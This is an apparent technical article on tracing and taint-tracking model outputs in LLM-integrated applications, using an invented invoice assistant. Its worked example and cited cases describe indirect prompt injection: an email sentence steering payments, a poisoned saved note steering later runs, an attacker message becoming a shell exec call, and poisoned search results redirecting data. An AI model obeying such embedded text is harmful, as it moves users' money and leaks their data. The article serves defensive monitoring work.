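# Runtime monitoring of LLM-integrated applications: tracing control flow and the influence of model outputs

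## What must be traced when a program acts on model output

An LLM-integrated application is a program that calls a large language model (LLM) and lets the output affect what it does next. A growing share of ordinary software does this. *Large Language Models as Software Components* (Weber, 2024) gave an early, similar definition, in which the software generates the prompt and processes the output. An assistant that pays invoices is a clear example, while a chat window that only displays the reply is at most a marginal one.

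Runtime monitoring means recording what a program does while it runs and checking that record, during the run or afterwards. In ordinary software, the reasons for an action lie in the source code, so a list of the lines that ran explains much of what the program did. In an LLM-integrated application, part of the reason lies in the text the model received and what the model did with it, and testing before release cannot cover all the text that may arrive. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that operators should therefore treat failures and attacks as normal operating conditions and watch for them after deployment. This is a position paper, but its premise is hard to dispute for a program whose inputs include emails from other people.

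### From prompt to action

A call site is a point in the program that sends a prompt to a model. Developers usually write the prompt as a template, which is fixed text with slots that the program fills at each call with current values, such as a user's request, a retrieved document or the conversation so far. The program then parses the text the model returns, for example by looking for a single word or reading the fields of a structured object. The filled-in prompt and the model's actual output each explain little alone, and *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the two together a recorded call.

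The output is often a tool call, a structured request that the program run a named function with given arguments. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes how the program sends the prompt with descriptions of the available tools, and the model returns a tool call. The program then runs the matching code and sends the result back to the model, along with everything sent before. Because the model executes nothing itself, the developer can record every tool call in code they control.

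The harness is the code that builds prompts, dispatches tool calls and repeats the cycle. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents to see whether the model, the program or the user decides the next step. In nine of them, the model selects the tools and directs the work. In two, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, the program fixes the order of the stages and calls the model at set points. In Aider, the user picks the files and starts each round of edits, and the model has no tools to call. The remaining agent mixes program control with model control. Eight of the 13 run a simple loop that calls the model repeatedly until a stop signal. Someone tracing an agent can list the possible paths from the code beforehand if the program fixes the order, but if the model chooses the steps, much of the path only becomes known during the run. All 13 are coding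 agents, so the proportions may not hold for other applications, such as an accounting assistant.

Some of the branching logic is in the prompts. An instruction such as "if the input is ambiguous, ask for clarification" is a conditional, but a record of executed lines will not show which branch the model followed. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured branching in the code and prompts of 118 components from 18 repositories, and compared it with maintenance effort while holding code size fixed. Branching in the code hardly correlated with that effort (0.06 on average), while branching in the prompts correlated weakly (0.27). Although the study concerns maintenance rather than monitoring, it is some evidence that developers have to manage prompt conditionals as program logic. These applications can also have many call sites. One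 component of MetaGPT, a framework for building agents, calls a model from 12 separate points.

Many applications have memory as well: text that the program stores in one run and places in a prompt during another.

### An example run

In this invented example, a small company uses an assistant for supplier emails. Its prompt template instructs the model to hold invoices for the Friday payment round unless something calls for earlier payment. One Tuesday, a user types "deal with today's supplier emails", and there are three. Email A contains an invoice for €4,200, Email B is a trade newsletter, and Email C includes a sentence saying that supplier invoices should be paid today.

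1. In the sorting call, the program puts the three emails into a prompt and asks for one word on each, urgent or routine. The model returns "routine" for A and B and "urgent" for C.
2. The program branches on that answer. With at least one urgent email it carries on immediately; with none it would have left the whole batch until Friday.
3. In the action call, the program sends the user's request, all three emails and the descriptions of three tools: `schedule_payment`, `hold_invoice` and `save_note`. The model returns `schedule_payment` with the supplier and the amount from A, and `save_note` with the text "Pay supplier invoices on the day they arrive."
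4. The harness runs both functions.
5. On Wednesday another invoice comes in. The program places the saved note in the prompt, and the model schedules that payment the same day, although none of Wednesday's emails mentions urgency.

A supplies the content of Tuesday's payment that names the supplier and the amount. C changes the decision twice, by changing which branch the program takes in step 2 and by changing the choice from `hold_invoice` to `schedule_payment` in step 3, but none of its words appear in the payment's arguments. B neither supplies content to the payment nor changes the decision. It determines one word of the sorting call's output, its own "routine", but the program would have taken the same branch without it.

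Deleting A also stops the payment, because nothing is left to pay. But changing the amount in A runs the same tool with a different number, whereas changing the request in C changes which tool runs. "A supplies content" is shorthand for this difference.

All of this is assumed. In a real run, someone would have to find it out. They would also have to find out whether C came from an honest supplier or a fraudster, because the program takes the same steps either way.

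### How an output steers the program

A model output can act on the program in six ways, and the example run contains five of them.

- It can be a branch condition. One word from the sorting call decides whether a whole block of code runs. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, grade how much of an input survives in an output on five levels, from verbatim copy down to no trace, and a one-word verdict sits only one step above no trace. It can still move money.
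- It can select the tool, here `schedule_payment` over `hold_invoice`.
- It can supply an argument, such as the €4,200. A wrong argument in the right tool can do as much damage as the wrong tool.
- It can be code that the program runs. The example has no such step, but OpenClaw, a widely used personal assistant, did. In the vulnerability catalogued as CVE-2026-22175, which Xu, Cheng and colleagues describe, an attacker's message containing a shell command enters the prompt; if the model turns it into a call to the `exec` tool, the program runs it and the password file leaks. The same content returned as prose would have done nothing, as no code path executes prose.
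- It can become text in a later prompt. The harness sends a tool call back to the model with its result, so each output is part of the next input. Weber describes a system called LowCode in which one model call drafts a workflow that then goes into the prompt of another.
- It can persist as a stored note and act long after the run that produced it. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, give a case in which an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast on one day and, three days later, retrieves it and writes the figures into a report.

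Weber sorts model components by whether the program processes their output as data or lets it control what runs next, and treats these as mutually exclusive. That works for classifying architectures but is too coarse for tracing, because the action call returns both a tool name, which is control, and an amount, which is data, in a single output. A monitor has to keep the tool name and the amount separate.

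### Three questions

People want to learn from a monitor what happened, what influenced it, and whether it would have happened without that influence. A system that works well for one of these can be useless for another.

The question of what happened is easy to answer in principle, because the harness can record each operation as it runs. A trace is the linked record of one run, made up of spans. Each span is one timed operation with attributes (the prompt, the tool name, the arguments) and a parent, the operation it belongs to. Tuesday's trace would have spans for the sorting call, the action call and the two tool executions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results as observable, but not the model's internal reasoning, which is a typical choice. Wednesday's run produces a separate trace, and nothing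 in that trace links it to C unless someone stored the note's origin with the note.

It is harder to trace what influenced the payment. The trace shows that all three emails were in the prompt of the action call and came before the payment, but this doesn't establish that any of them mattered. For this reason, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agent records, does not count "came before" as a relation between steps. It distinguishes between links that the running system emitted, links inferred afterwards, and links that the model itself declared. In the example, the link from the word "urgent" to the action call is recorded, because an ordinary `if` statement made it, but the link from email C to the word "urgent" is inferred. Asking the model for its reasons does not confirm the inferred link, because a model may cite a passage it did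 not use or act on a stored note it never mentions.

A counterfactual test checks whether the payment would have happened otherwise by changing or removing an input and seeing whether the action still occurs. An input can influence the decision even if removing it would not stop the action. Suppose the sender of C had sent it twice. Both copies may well have influenced the decision, but the payment would still happen if either one were deleted, so a test that removes one email at a time would find no effect from either. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues) reports this failure for methods that remove one passage at a time from prompts with duplicated content.

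None of this establishes whether the payment was right. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence for a decision from influence on it. The distinction matters here because C caused the payment without providing a good reason for it.

### Sources, sinks and labels

A monitor traces influence from sources to sinks. A source is a point where data with a given level of trust or secrecy enters the application, and a sink is an operation whose effect matters, such as making a payment, sending an email or executing code. Cai and colleagues define sources more narrowly, as tools whose return value may contain attacker-controlled content. Their definition covers the inbox but leaves out secrets, so a monitor that should detect a salary file leaving the company has to treat the file store as a source too. A label is a tag on a value that records its source and how far that source is trusted. In the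 example, each email gets its own label on arrival, and `schedule_payment` is the sink that matters most. `save_note` should also be treated as a sink, since Wednesday's payment went through it.

A source can affect a sink in two ways. Content flow means material from the source appears in a later value, copied or reworded. For example, the €4,200 comes from A, and the saved note rewords material from C. Control influence means the source changes which action the program takes, whether or not its content appears in that action.

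The phrase "whether or not" marks a difference from Cai and colleagues, who reserve their term, implicit control influence, for cases in which none of the source's content appears in the sink's arguments. Their own example does not quite fit that definition. In it, a poisoned search result tells an agent to submit its findings to an attacker's address, and the agent calls a tool that sends data out instead of the one that would normally run next. The search result changes the choice of tool, but the attacker's address is also copied from it into the new call's arguments, so the example involves both control influence and content flow. Real attacks will often combine the two, since a thief usually has to supply an address or an account number. C involves control influence without content flow, which is harder to catch.

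### Where taint tracking stops

Taint tracking is a standard technique for following data from source to sink. It marks values that enter from a source, and each operation that uses a marked value passes the mark to its result. For example, joining a marked string to an unmarked one produces a marked string. If a marked value reaches a sink, the tracker reports it. Where a function's code is missing or would take too much computation to analyse, the tracker uses a data-flow summary, a short statement of which inputs reach the output.

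This doesn't work for a model call. Xu, Cheng and colleagues write the call as *o* = *M*(*T*[*p*₁, …, *pₙ*]), where *T* is the template, the *p*s are the placeholder values, *M* is the model and *o* is the output. The tracker must determine whether each *p* reached *o*. For a library function, someone could read the code and write the summary once. *M* has weights and no program text, and the answer changes from call to call because the model may copy a placeholder in one prompt, reduce it to a single word in another and ignore it in a third.

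Without a summary, there are two crude options. The first is to treat the output as fresh, unmarked data, which loses every flow through the model. According to Xu, Cheng and colleagues, the widely used code scanners CodeQL and Semgrep do this. The second is to mark the whole output with the labels of every input. This misses nothing, but it produces label creep, the spread of labels to values that did not depend on the labelled source. The error may look tolerable for a single call, since *Sightline* found that 12–14% of placeholders did not reach the output across call sites from 2,103 families of open-source repositories. But applications chain their calls. In the example, the newsletter's label would spread to Tuesday's payment and the saved note, and through the note to Wednesday's payment and whatever the assistant stores next. After a week, nearly every action would carry nearly every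 label, so an alert about any one of them would be of little use.

Control influence adds another difficulty. When ordinary code branches on a marked value, an analyst can see the `if` statement and decide that everything inside the branch depends on that value. In the action call, as Cai and colleagues point out, the equivalent of the `if` happens inside the model's weights and leaves no statement to inspect. Comparing the payment's arguments with the three emails does not reveal the control influence either. The arguments clearly match email A but share nothing with email C, which caused the payment to go out on Tuesday.

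## Recording model calls and tool calls in one trace

To find out what the assistant did on Tuesday, someone needs a single record of the sorting call, the action call and the two tool executions. With separate logs, the model client may record two prompts and the payment service one payment, but if the assistant handles several users at once, only the timestamps suggest which prompt led to which payment. Distributed tracing, which engineers developed for requests that pass through many services, avoids this guesswork by giving each run an identifier and attaching it to every operation in the run.

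OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes formats and libraries for such traces. Its semantic conventions are agreed names for spans and attributes. For example, tools that follow them store a model call's temperature under `gen_ai.request.temperature`.

### Building the trace

Most of the work consists of putting wrappers around code that the harness already has.

1. When a request arrives, open a root span, which is a span without a parent. This creates the trace identifier for the run.
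2. Open a child span around each model call. Store the prompt before sending it, and the output once it is complete.
3. Open a child span around each tool execution. Store the arguments, the result and the identifier attached to the model's tool call.
4. Do the same around each document retrieval and each read or write of memory, and store the identifiers of the items.
5. If the application delegates work to another agent, open a span for that too.
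6. Whenever a call leaves the process, put the trace identifier and the current span's identifier into the outgoing message. The receiving program reads them and opens its own spans beneath the caller's.
7. Close the root span after the last operation has finished.

Within one process, the tracing library keeps the current span in a variable and makes it the parent of the next span that opens, so developers rarely have to pass identifiers by hand unless a call crosses a process boundary.

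Suppose `schedule_payment` runs on a separate payment server and the notes are stored in the assistant's own database. The two days would then produce the traces below. The company defined the names that begin with `app.` and the spans for the inbox and the memory. The other names follow OpenTelemetry.

```
TUESDAY, trace 7c1e
invoke_agent supplier-assistant
├─ read_inbox                       app.item_ids = A, B, C
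├─ chat model-x                     app.call_site = sorting
│                                   app.placeholders = A, B, C
│                                   output: routine, routine, urgent
├─ chat model-x                     app.call_site = action
│                                   app.placeholders = request, A, B, C
│                                   output: call_1, call_2
├─ execute_tool schedule_payment    gen_ai.tool.call.id = call_1
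│  └─ tools/call schedule_payment   (on the payment server)
└─ execute_tool save_note           gen_ai.tool.call.id = call_2
   └─ write_memory                  app.memory_id = note_17

WEDNESDAY, trace b90a (shortened)
invoke_agent supplier-assistant
├─ read_memory                      app.memory_id = note_17
├─ chat model-x                     app.placeholders = note_17, ...
└─ execute_tool schedule_payment    gen_ai.tool.call.id = call_9
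```

The identifier `note_17` is all that joins the two days.

### OpenTelemetry's names for model and agent operations

Each `chat` span records one call to a model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* calls these inference spans and requires only the operation and the provider in every case. It also requires the requested model's name if available and the seed if the request includes one, and it recommends the other settings. The prompt, the output, the system instructions and the tool descriptions are all opt-in, so an application can follow the conventions without storing any prompt, and its trace will then hold too little to explain why the payment went out. Storing prompts and outputs raises questions of redaction and storage, because OpenTelemetry warns that they are likely to contain personal data.

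OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add names for units larger than a single model or tool call. An `invoke_agent` span covers an agent's run. It is a client span if the agent runs on a remote service, such as Amazon's Bedrock Agents, and an internal span if the agent runs inside the application's process. An `invoke_workflow` span covers a workflow that coordinates several agents.

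Frameworks distinguish agents from workflows differently. In ADK, one agent can direct others, and ADK's instrumentation reports all of them as `invoke_agent`. CrewAI has a separate concept of a crew, so its instrumentation should report `invoke_workflow` for a crew. The same arrangement of agents can therefore produce different trees, and a count of workflows across both frameworks would be wrong. The example has a single agent, so its root is an `invoke_agent` span.

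An `execute_tool` span records a tool's execution. The April 2026 list of predefined operations also includes retrieval, but it has no operation for reading or writing memory. OpenTelemetry allows custom names, so the tree uses `write_memory` and `read_memory`.

A second set of conventions covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and the servers that provide their tools. Its attributes begin with `mcp.` and include the method and the protocol version. The tool's name is still recorded under `gen_ai.tool.name`, and OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, points out that `mcp.tool.name` is not part of the convention.

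All of these names may still change. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's own pages labelled both sets "Development", meaning that they were not yet stable. Wang (2026), writing for a vendor in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions into their own repository in June, and that the repository still had the Development label and no official release by 21 August. A claim that the conventions stabilised in June also circulated, and Business Tech Navigator, a secondary site, describes a "release" that standardises how tools record model calls. The notice on the old page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, gives the new location but no stability level. Wang's account is more specific, so it is safer to assume that the conventions are still unfinished. Anyone building on them should check the repository and store the version with each span.

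In an earlier change, version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to Greptime (2026), a database vendor that has tracked the releases. A saved query for the old name finds nothing in the new spans and raises no error. OpenTelemetry says that instrumentation from version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old names unless the operator sets an environment variable. This protects saved queries, but two services in one trace may then use different names for the same attribute.

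### Passing the trace to a tool server

To run a tool over MCP, the harness sends the server a `tools/call` request. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026, reserves three keys for trace context in the request's `_meta` field: `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. With the other metadata left out, the payment request would look like this:

```json
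{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "schedule_payment",
    "arguments": {"supplier": "Supplier A", "amount": "4200.00"},
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-7c1e5b0f2a9d4c3e8b6f1a2d3c4e5f60-a1b2c3d4e5f60718-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The value of `traceparent` has four parts. The `00` is the version of the format, the 32 characters after it identify the trace, and the next 16 identify the calling span. The final `01` means that the caller may be recording this trace. The payment server opens its own span with the same trace identifier and makes the calling span its parent. Of the other two keys, `tracestate` carries extra data for tracing vendors, and `baggage` carries the application's own key-value pairs.

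Because the context is inside the message, it doesn't depend on HTTP headers, and OpenObserve notes that the same method works for a local server that communicates through standard input and output. The keys must also be spelled the same way everywhere. SEP-414, the Model Context Protocol proposal that fixed their names, gives the example of one library writing `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` where another looks for `traceparent`, which would break the trace. With shared names, according to the release-candidate post from Model Context Protocol (2026), a single tree should run from the host application through the client library and the server to whatever the server calls.

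That is the best case, because the specification sets the format of the keys but does not require anyone to send or use them. If the payment server ignores them, the company's trace stops at its own `execute_tool` span. An outside supplier of tools may also keep its spans in its own system, so the company would have the trace identifier but not the supplier's spans. The server's name and version are no more reliable, because MCP does not verify them, and the specification advises against basing security decisions on them.

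The July revision also removed sessions, so each request must now carry everything the server needs. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* page still lists the attribute `mcp.session.id`, but a monitor that groups calls by it needs another key for servers on the new version. A server that needs to keep state between calls can now return an explicit identifier, such as a shopping-basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. This helps monitoring because the identifier appears in the recorded arguments, whereas session state was previously in transport metadata.

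### What a parent-child link means

A parent-child link means that one operation ran as part of another. The parent starts first and normally stays open until the child finishes. In Tuesday's tree, the parent of `execute_tool schedule_payment` is the root span. The action call, whose output requested the payment, is a sibling of the tool span because it had already ended when the harness ran the tool. A developer could place the tool span under the action call, but that would change only how the trace is displayed.

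The order of the spans can also mislead readers. The model requested `schedule_payment` and `save_note` in the same output, and neither request depended on the other, but a reader might think the payment prompted the note because `save_note` comes later.

The tool call's identifier is better evidence. `call_1` appears in both the action call's output and the tool span, so the record shows that this output requested this execution, but not which email led the model to request it. Tuesday's tree would have had the same shape if the user had asked for immediate payment and email C had made no difference.

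### Schemas that add more relations

Several research schemas are meant to record more than nesting. *AgentOps* (Dong, Lu and Zhu, 2024) is a taxonomy of what to trace over an agent's life, including plans and guardrail checks as well as model and tool calls. In the example, the trace would then have a place for a plan such as "pay A today", if the assistant made one. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad and colleagues, 2026) divides its logs into operational, cognitive and contextual records. These roughly cover, in order, the calls that ran, the model's prompts and stated reasoning, and the exchanges with outside systems. Stated reasoning makes a long run easier to read, but it does not confirm which email affected what the assistant did.

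*PROV-AGENT* (Souza and colleagues, 2025) departs further from the tree structure by recording a graph. It extends PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for recording where data came from. PROV has nodes for data items and activities, and edges for relations such as "used", "was generated by" and "was derived from". PROV-AGENT adds agents, prompts, model calls and responses to the same graph. In the example, Tuesday's run generated the note and Wednesday's model call used it, so a query could trace Wednesday's payment back to Tuesday's emails even though the two runs have separate trace identifiers. OpenTelemetry has a simpler way to connect the runs. It allows links between spans in different traces, so `read_memory` on Wednesday could be linked to `write_memory` on Tuesday.

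The program can record "used" and "was generated by" as the operations run, but "was derived from" is a stronger claim that someone has to infer. The action call used all the emails and generated the text of the note, but no wrapper can observe that the text came from C. Having an edge for derivation doesn't supply the evidence for it. If the software marks the note as derived from everything in the prompt, the result is label creep.

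### The minimum record

A trace must include prompts if it will later be used to analyze influence, because an analyst will want to repeat the action call with email C removed and everything else unchanged. Prompts are unnecessary if the trace is used only to find slow calls. The table lists what repeating the call requires and where OpenTelemetry's April 2026 conventions have a place for it.

| What to record | Place in the conventions | Use in the example |
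| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact prompt, with system instructions and tool descriptions | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.tool.definitions`, all opt-in | Repeating the action call |
| Placeholder boundaries | None | Finding which part of the prompt is email C |
| Raw output | `gen_ai.output.messages`, opt-in | Checking the amount before the program parsed it |
| Model version | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | Repeating the call on the same model |
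| Sampling settings | `gen_ai.request.temperature`, `gen_ai.request.top_p`, `gen_ai.request.seed` and others | Repeating the call with the same degree of randomness |
| Tool results | Messages in a later prompt, opt-in, or the tool span | Checking what the payment server returned |
| Identifiers of memory items | None | Connecting Wednesday to Tuesday |

Developers are most likely to miss the field for placeholder boundaries. OpenTelemetry's format divides a prompt into messages, and messages into parts such as text or a tool result. If the template joins three emails into one block of text, the trace stores them as a single part and doesn't mark where each email begins and ends. Searching for the emails afterwards is unreliable, because the program may have shortened or reformatted them, and one email may quote another. An attacker can also write text that looks like the start of a new email.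 The code that fills the template should therefore record each placeholder's name, its start and end position in the finished prompt, and the identifier of the item that filled it. A wrapper around the model client can't record these reliably because it receives only the finished text.

Truncation can make these positions useless. OpenTelemetry allows instrumentation to let users filter or shorten recorded messages. If the instrumentation stores only the first 2,000 characters of the prompt and email C starts at character 2,300, email C's positions point to text that is missing from the trace.

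The model's name needs two fields because applications often request a general name and receive a specific version. In OpenTelemetry's examples, the application requests `gpt-4` and gets a response from `gpt-4-0613`. Without the second name, someone repeating the call a month later may be testing a different model. The provider's name can also be wrong, since many services accept requests in OpenAI's format, and instrumentation may record "openai" for a model that another company hosts. Identical settings don't guarantee an identical answer either. OpenTelemetry says only that using the same seed makes the same result more likely, so a single repeat that ends in `hold_invoice` would be weak evidence that C caused the payment.

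Most tool results appear in the next prompt, but those from the end of a run are easy to lose. On Tuesday, the run ended after the two tools ran, so the payment server's reply never went into a prompt. The tool span is the only reliable place to record it.

### Where traces break

Asynchronous code often loses the trace context. Suppose `save_note` puts the note on a queue, and a background worker writes it a minute later. The worker has no access to the variable that held the current span, so `write_memory` becomes the root of a separate trace, and the record no longer connects the note to Tuesday's emails. To prevent this, the program has to store the trace context with the queued item. The module *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation* in Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, does this for MCP sessions with a wrapper that keeps an item and its context together.

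An extension to MCP lets a server answer a call to a long-running tool with a task identifier, which the client uses to check on the work later. The tool span may then close within milliseconds and appear successful, even though the work, such as a payment, hasn't been done yet. The spans for the later checks need to include the same task identifier.

Retries can make one decision by the model look like two in the trace. If a connection breaks while the server is responding, the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires the client to send the call again as a new request with a new request identifier. The trace would then contain two requests, and if the payment server had already scheduled the payment, there might also be two payments. A call can also be repeated without any fault. A server that needs confirmation from the user returns a result marked `input_required`, and the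 client sends the original call again with the answer. In both cases, the harness should attach the model's own identifier for the call, `call_1`, and an attempt number to every attempt. The trace then shows that the model requested one payment, and the server's records can show how many it made.

When a model streams its output, the function that starts the stream returns before the output is complete, so a wrapper that closes the span at that moment may store an empty answer. The span has to stay open until the stream ends. If the user cancels halfway, the span should keep the partial text and the reason for stopping. Some harnesses run a tool as soon as its arguments are complete, while the model is still writing. The tool span then starts before the model span ends, and sorting spans by end time can put the tool call before the model call that requested it.

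Some tool calls don't pass through the harness. Several model providers can run a web search on their own servers during a model call. Such a search has no `execute_tool` span, although the pages it returns may be as untrustworthy as email C. The application can record only what the provider includes in the response. A remote agent leaves a larger gap in the trace, since a single client-side `invoke_agent` span may represent dozens of steps. Kernel tracing, which records what programs ask the operating system to do, can't fill this gap from the company's machines because the steps run elsewhere.

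Framework updates can remove spans without causing any visible fault. Instrumentation often replaces a library's internal functions, which a new version may rename or drop. In the server-side part of its MCP tracing, Strands Agents replaces private functions that are stable only within version 1 of the MCP package, so it makes the replacements only for that version. Version 2 passes trace context on its own. With a tool that lacks such a version check, the assistant would keep paying invoices while its spans disappeared. Comparing the number of model-call spans with the provider's usage count each day would catch many such losses. Fault injection, which means breaking something on purpose, can check that the comparison raises an alarm.

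## Following a model output through the program's code

Tuesday's trace contains the action call's output and, a few operations later, the arguments of the payment. Between the two, the harness parsed the output, looked up a function by name and built a database record. If the program only copied the amount, an analyst can compare the output with the arguments and see where the amount came from. This comparison fails if the program converts the value, joins it to other text or only tests it in an `if` statement.

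Dynamic taint tracking can follow a model's output through those steps while the program runs, but it can't track data through the model call itself. In this section, the source is the model's output, and its label names the call that produced it, `sorting` or `action`. Identifying which email influenced that output also requires labels that carry across the model call.

### The propagation rules

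The tracker keeps a set of labels beside each value. If L(x) stands for the labels on x, these rules cover most code:

| Operation | Example | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model call | `out = action_call(p)` | L(out) = {action} |
| Constant | `x = "EUR"` | L(x) is empty |
| Assignment | `x = y` | L(x) = L(y), replacing any labels x had before |
| Concatenation | `z = x + y` | L(z) = L(x) ∪ L(y) |
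| Function call | `r = f(x)` | f's parameter takes L(x), and r takes the labels of the value f returns |
| Sink | `pay(x)` | Record L(x) and check it |

Applied to the code that carries out the payment, they give the following result:

```
out    = action_call(prompt)            # {action}
call   = parse_json(out)                # each field: {action}
amount = to_decimal(call["amount"])     # {action}
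ref    = "Invoice " + call["supplier"]  # {action}
row    = make_row(ref, amount, "EUR")   # ref, amount: {action}; "EUR": none
db.insert("payments", row)              # sink
```

The record at the sink shows that the reference and the amount came from the action call and the currency from the program. This works only if the tracker labels each field separately. With one label for the whole row, the model would appear to have chosen the currency too.

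Labels can be even finer, applying to parts of a string. *Comment and Control* (2026) describes JAW, a tool that follows an attacker's text through automated workflows in Python and JavaScript. For each marked string, JAW stores the text, the ranges of characters that came from a source, and the origin of each range. JAW follows text towards a model request, but the same format works for model output. In `ref`, the supplier's name would have the label `action`, and the word "Invoice" would have no label.

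Character ranges help reduce false alarms. Nearly every tool argument in an LLM-integrated application comes from the model, so alerting on every labelled value would flag every payment. For a database query, the monitor can instead check where the labelled characters are and raise an alert only when they form something other than data, such as an SQL keyword. The database treats a supplier's name as data if the program passes it separately from the SQL command, but may interpret part of the name as an instruction if the program pastes it into the command.

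When the program runs code written by the model, the tracker must give every constant in that code the label of the text that contained it. Constants normally have no label because a developer wrote them, but if the model writes the line `schedule_payment("Supplier A", 4200)`, the constant 4200 came from the model. If the code runs in a separate process without a tracker, the safest choice is to label everything it returns.

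Labels often disappear in functions that the tracker can't follow. JSON parsers and number conversions often run as compiled native code, so someone has to write a rule for each. The taint tracker in *Mystra* (2026) depends on such rules, and the paper describes this as a limitation of all dynamic analyses based on instrumentation. If a rule is missing, the program raises no error, and the amount reaches the sink without a label, as if the developer had chosen it. *Mystra*'s tracker also loses labels when a value goes to external storage, unless someone adds a rule to restore them. In the example, Tuesday's note would go into the database without its label.

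Labels also have to stay attached to a value when the program sends it to another process. JAW puts them in a temporary wrapper around the value and unpacks them in the receiving process. The assistant could use the `baggage` key of its tool requests to tell the payment server which arguments came from the model, if the server has code to read it.

### A branch on the model's answer

The sorting call affects the payment without supplying any text for it. In short form, the program does this:

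```
answer = sorting_call(emails)    # "routine, routine, urgent"  {sorting}
if "urgent" in answer:
    route = "now"                # constant, no label
else:
    route = "friday"             # constant, no label
if route == "now":
    run_action_call()
```

Under the rules above, `route` has no label, because the program used a labelled value only in the comparison and then assigned a constant that a developer had typed. The tracker therefore finds no label at the second `if`, and the record makes it look as if the model output had no influence on whether the program continued on Tuesday. Program analysts call this an implicit flow, meaning control influence that passes through a branch in the code.

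Dropping the label is sometimes correct. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) presents AgentSecGraph, which analyses an agent's source code without running it. It ends a dependency when a constant overwrites the value. This is right for its purpose, because an attacker can't choose the text of a command that the program has replaced with a fixed one. In the invoice example, however, an attacker only needs to choose between two fixed routes.

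To keep the influence, the tracker needs a rule for branches. It maintains a stack of labels for the branches that the program is currently inside:

1. When the program enters a branch, push the labels of the condition onto the stack.
2. Add everything on the stack to each value assigned inside the branch, and to each sink called there.
3. When the two sides of the branch meet again, remove those labels from the stack.

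Now `route` gets the label `sorting`. The second `if` tests `route`, so the action call and both tools run with `sorting` on the stack. The payment's record contains `action` because the amount came from the action call, and `sorting` because the sorting call's answer allowed the payment to go ahead that day.

The tracker should store these as two kinds of label, one for content and one for control. If it merges them, an analyst can't tell whether the model wrote an amount or the program calculated it in a branch that ran because of the model's output.

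Some branches don't contain an `if`. A harness often looks up the requested tool in a table, with a line such as `TOOLS[call["name"]]`. The retrieved function is the developer's code and contains no text from the model, so a data-only tracker doesn't label it. But the model's output selected the function, so the result of the lookup should have a control label. The same applies to the rows returned by a database query, which may contain nothing the model wrote even though the model's search term selected them.

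*TaintP2X*, by He, Wang and colleagues, includes an example from gpt-engineer, a coding tool, that combines both kinds of influence. One model call selects a file path. A later call returns edits and a function name, and the program writes the edits to the file only if that name is `edit_repo_file`. The write therefore needs content labels from both calls and a control label from the later one.

### The branch that did not run

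A developer could write the same choice of route more briefly:

```
route = "friday"
if "urgent" in answer:
    route = "now"
```

If the answer doesn't contain "urgent", the program skips the assignment, so the branch rule never applies and `route` keeps the value "friday" without a label. But the invoices wait until Friday because of the model's answer. The tracker misses this influence because of how the code is written, and would have recorded it in the longer version.

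If an email caused the model to label an overdue invoice "routine", the company would pay late, and its record would show no influence from the model.

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can solve part of this problem. It covers both sides of the branch and shows that one of them can change `route`, so the tracker labels `route` at the end of the `if`, whichever side ran.

Control labels can't mark actions that never happened. If the assistant makes no payment on Tuesday, there is no payment to label, and the monitor can only record the condition, its labels and its result. A control label also doesn't show that the model's answer made a difference, since both sides of a branch may end in the same action. Checking this requires running the other side with the tools disabled, so that no money moves. *Mystra* proposes a related extension to its own tracker, which would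 record each marked condition and then search for inputs that lead down a controlled path to a sink.

### Why control labels spread

If every branch adds its labels, most of the program soon has them. Most of the coding agents that Rombaut examined call a model in a loop. When the model's output decides whether the loop continues, everything from the second round onwards depends on that output, including log entries and retry counters. An early exit such as `if not valid(out): return` has a similar effect, because the rest of the function runs only if the output passes the check.

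Everything the assistant does after step 2 depends on the word "urgent", so the payment, the note and every log entry would have the label `sorting`. These labels are correct but add little to the trace, which already shows that these operations came after the sorting call. This label creep occurs inside ordinary code, before any label has passed through another model call.

Following branches can also be slow. *Mystra* leaves out implicit flows, citing an overhead of 36.7 times in an earlier tool and no demonstrated improvement in detection. The detection argument concerns the six types of weakness that its tracker targets, and it doesn't apply to an assistant in which one word determines when money is transferred. The overhead may also matter less here, because it affects only the program's own code, not the time spent waiting for a model. In a hypothetical ten-second run where the assistant's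 code takes 20 milliseconds, even that overhead would add less than a second. It would matter more in an application that does heavy computation between calls.

A compromise with less overhead is to record the branch without spreading its labels. Whenever the program tests a labelled value, the tracker adds an event to the current span with the line number, the labels and the result. Tuesday's trace would gain an event for the test on "urgent", with the label `sorting` and the result true. Values assigned inside the branch stay unlabelled. To find out later why the payment ran on Tuesday, someone can read the events before it and check the source code to see which tests controlled it. This takes more work after an incident, but it keeps the labels meaningful.

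### Flaws on the path from model to operation

In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) looked for flaws on this path that allow remote code execution, in which an outsider gets a server to run code of their choosing. Their tool, LLMSmith, starts from functions that execute code, such as Python's `exec`, and works backwards through their callers until it reaches functions that application developers use. The researchers found 20 flaws in 11 frameworks. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and the other allowed an attacker to read and write arbitrary files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20.

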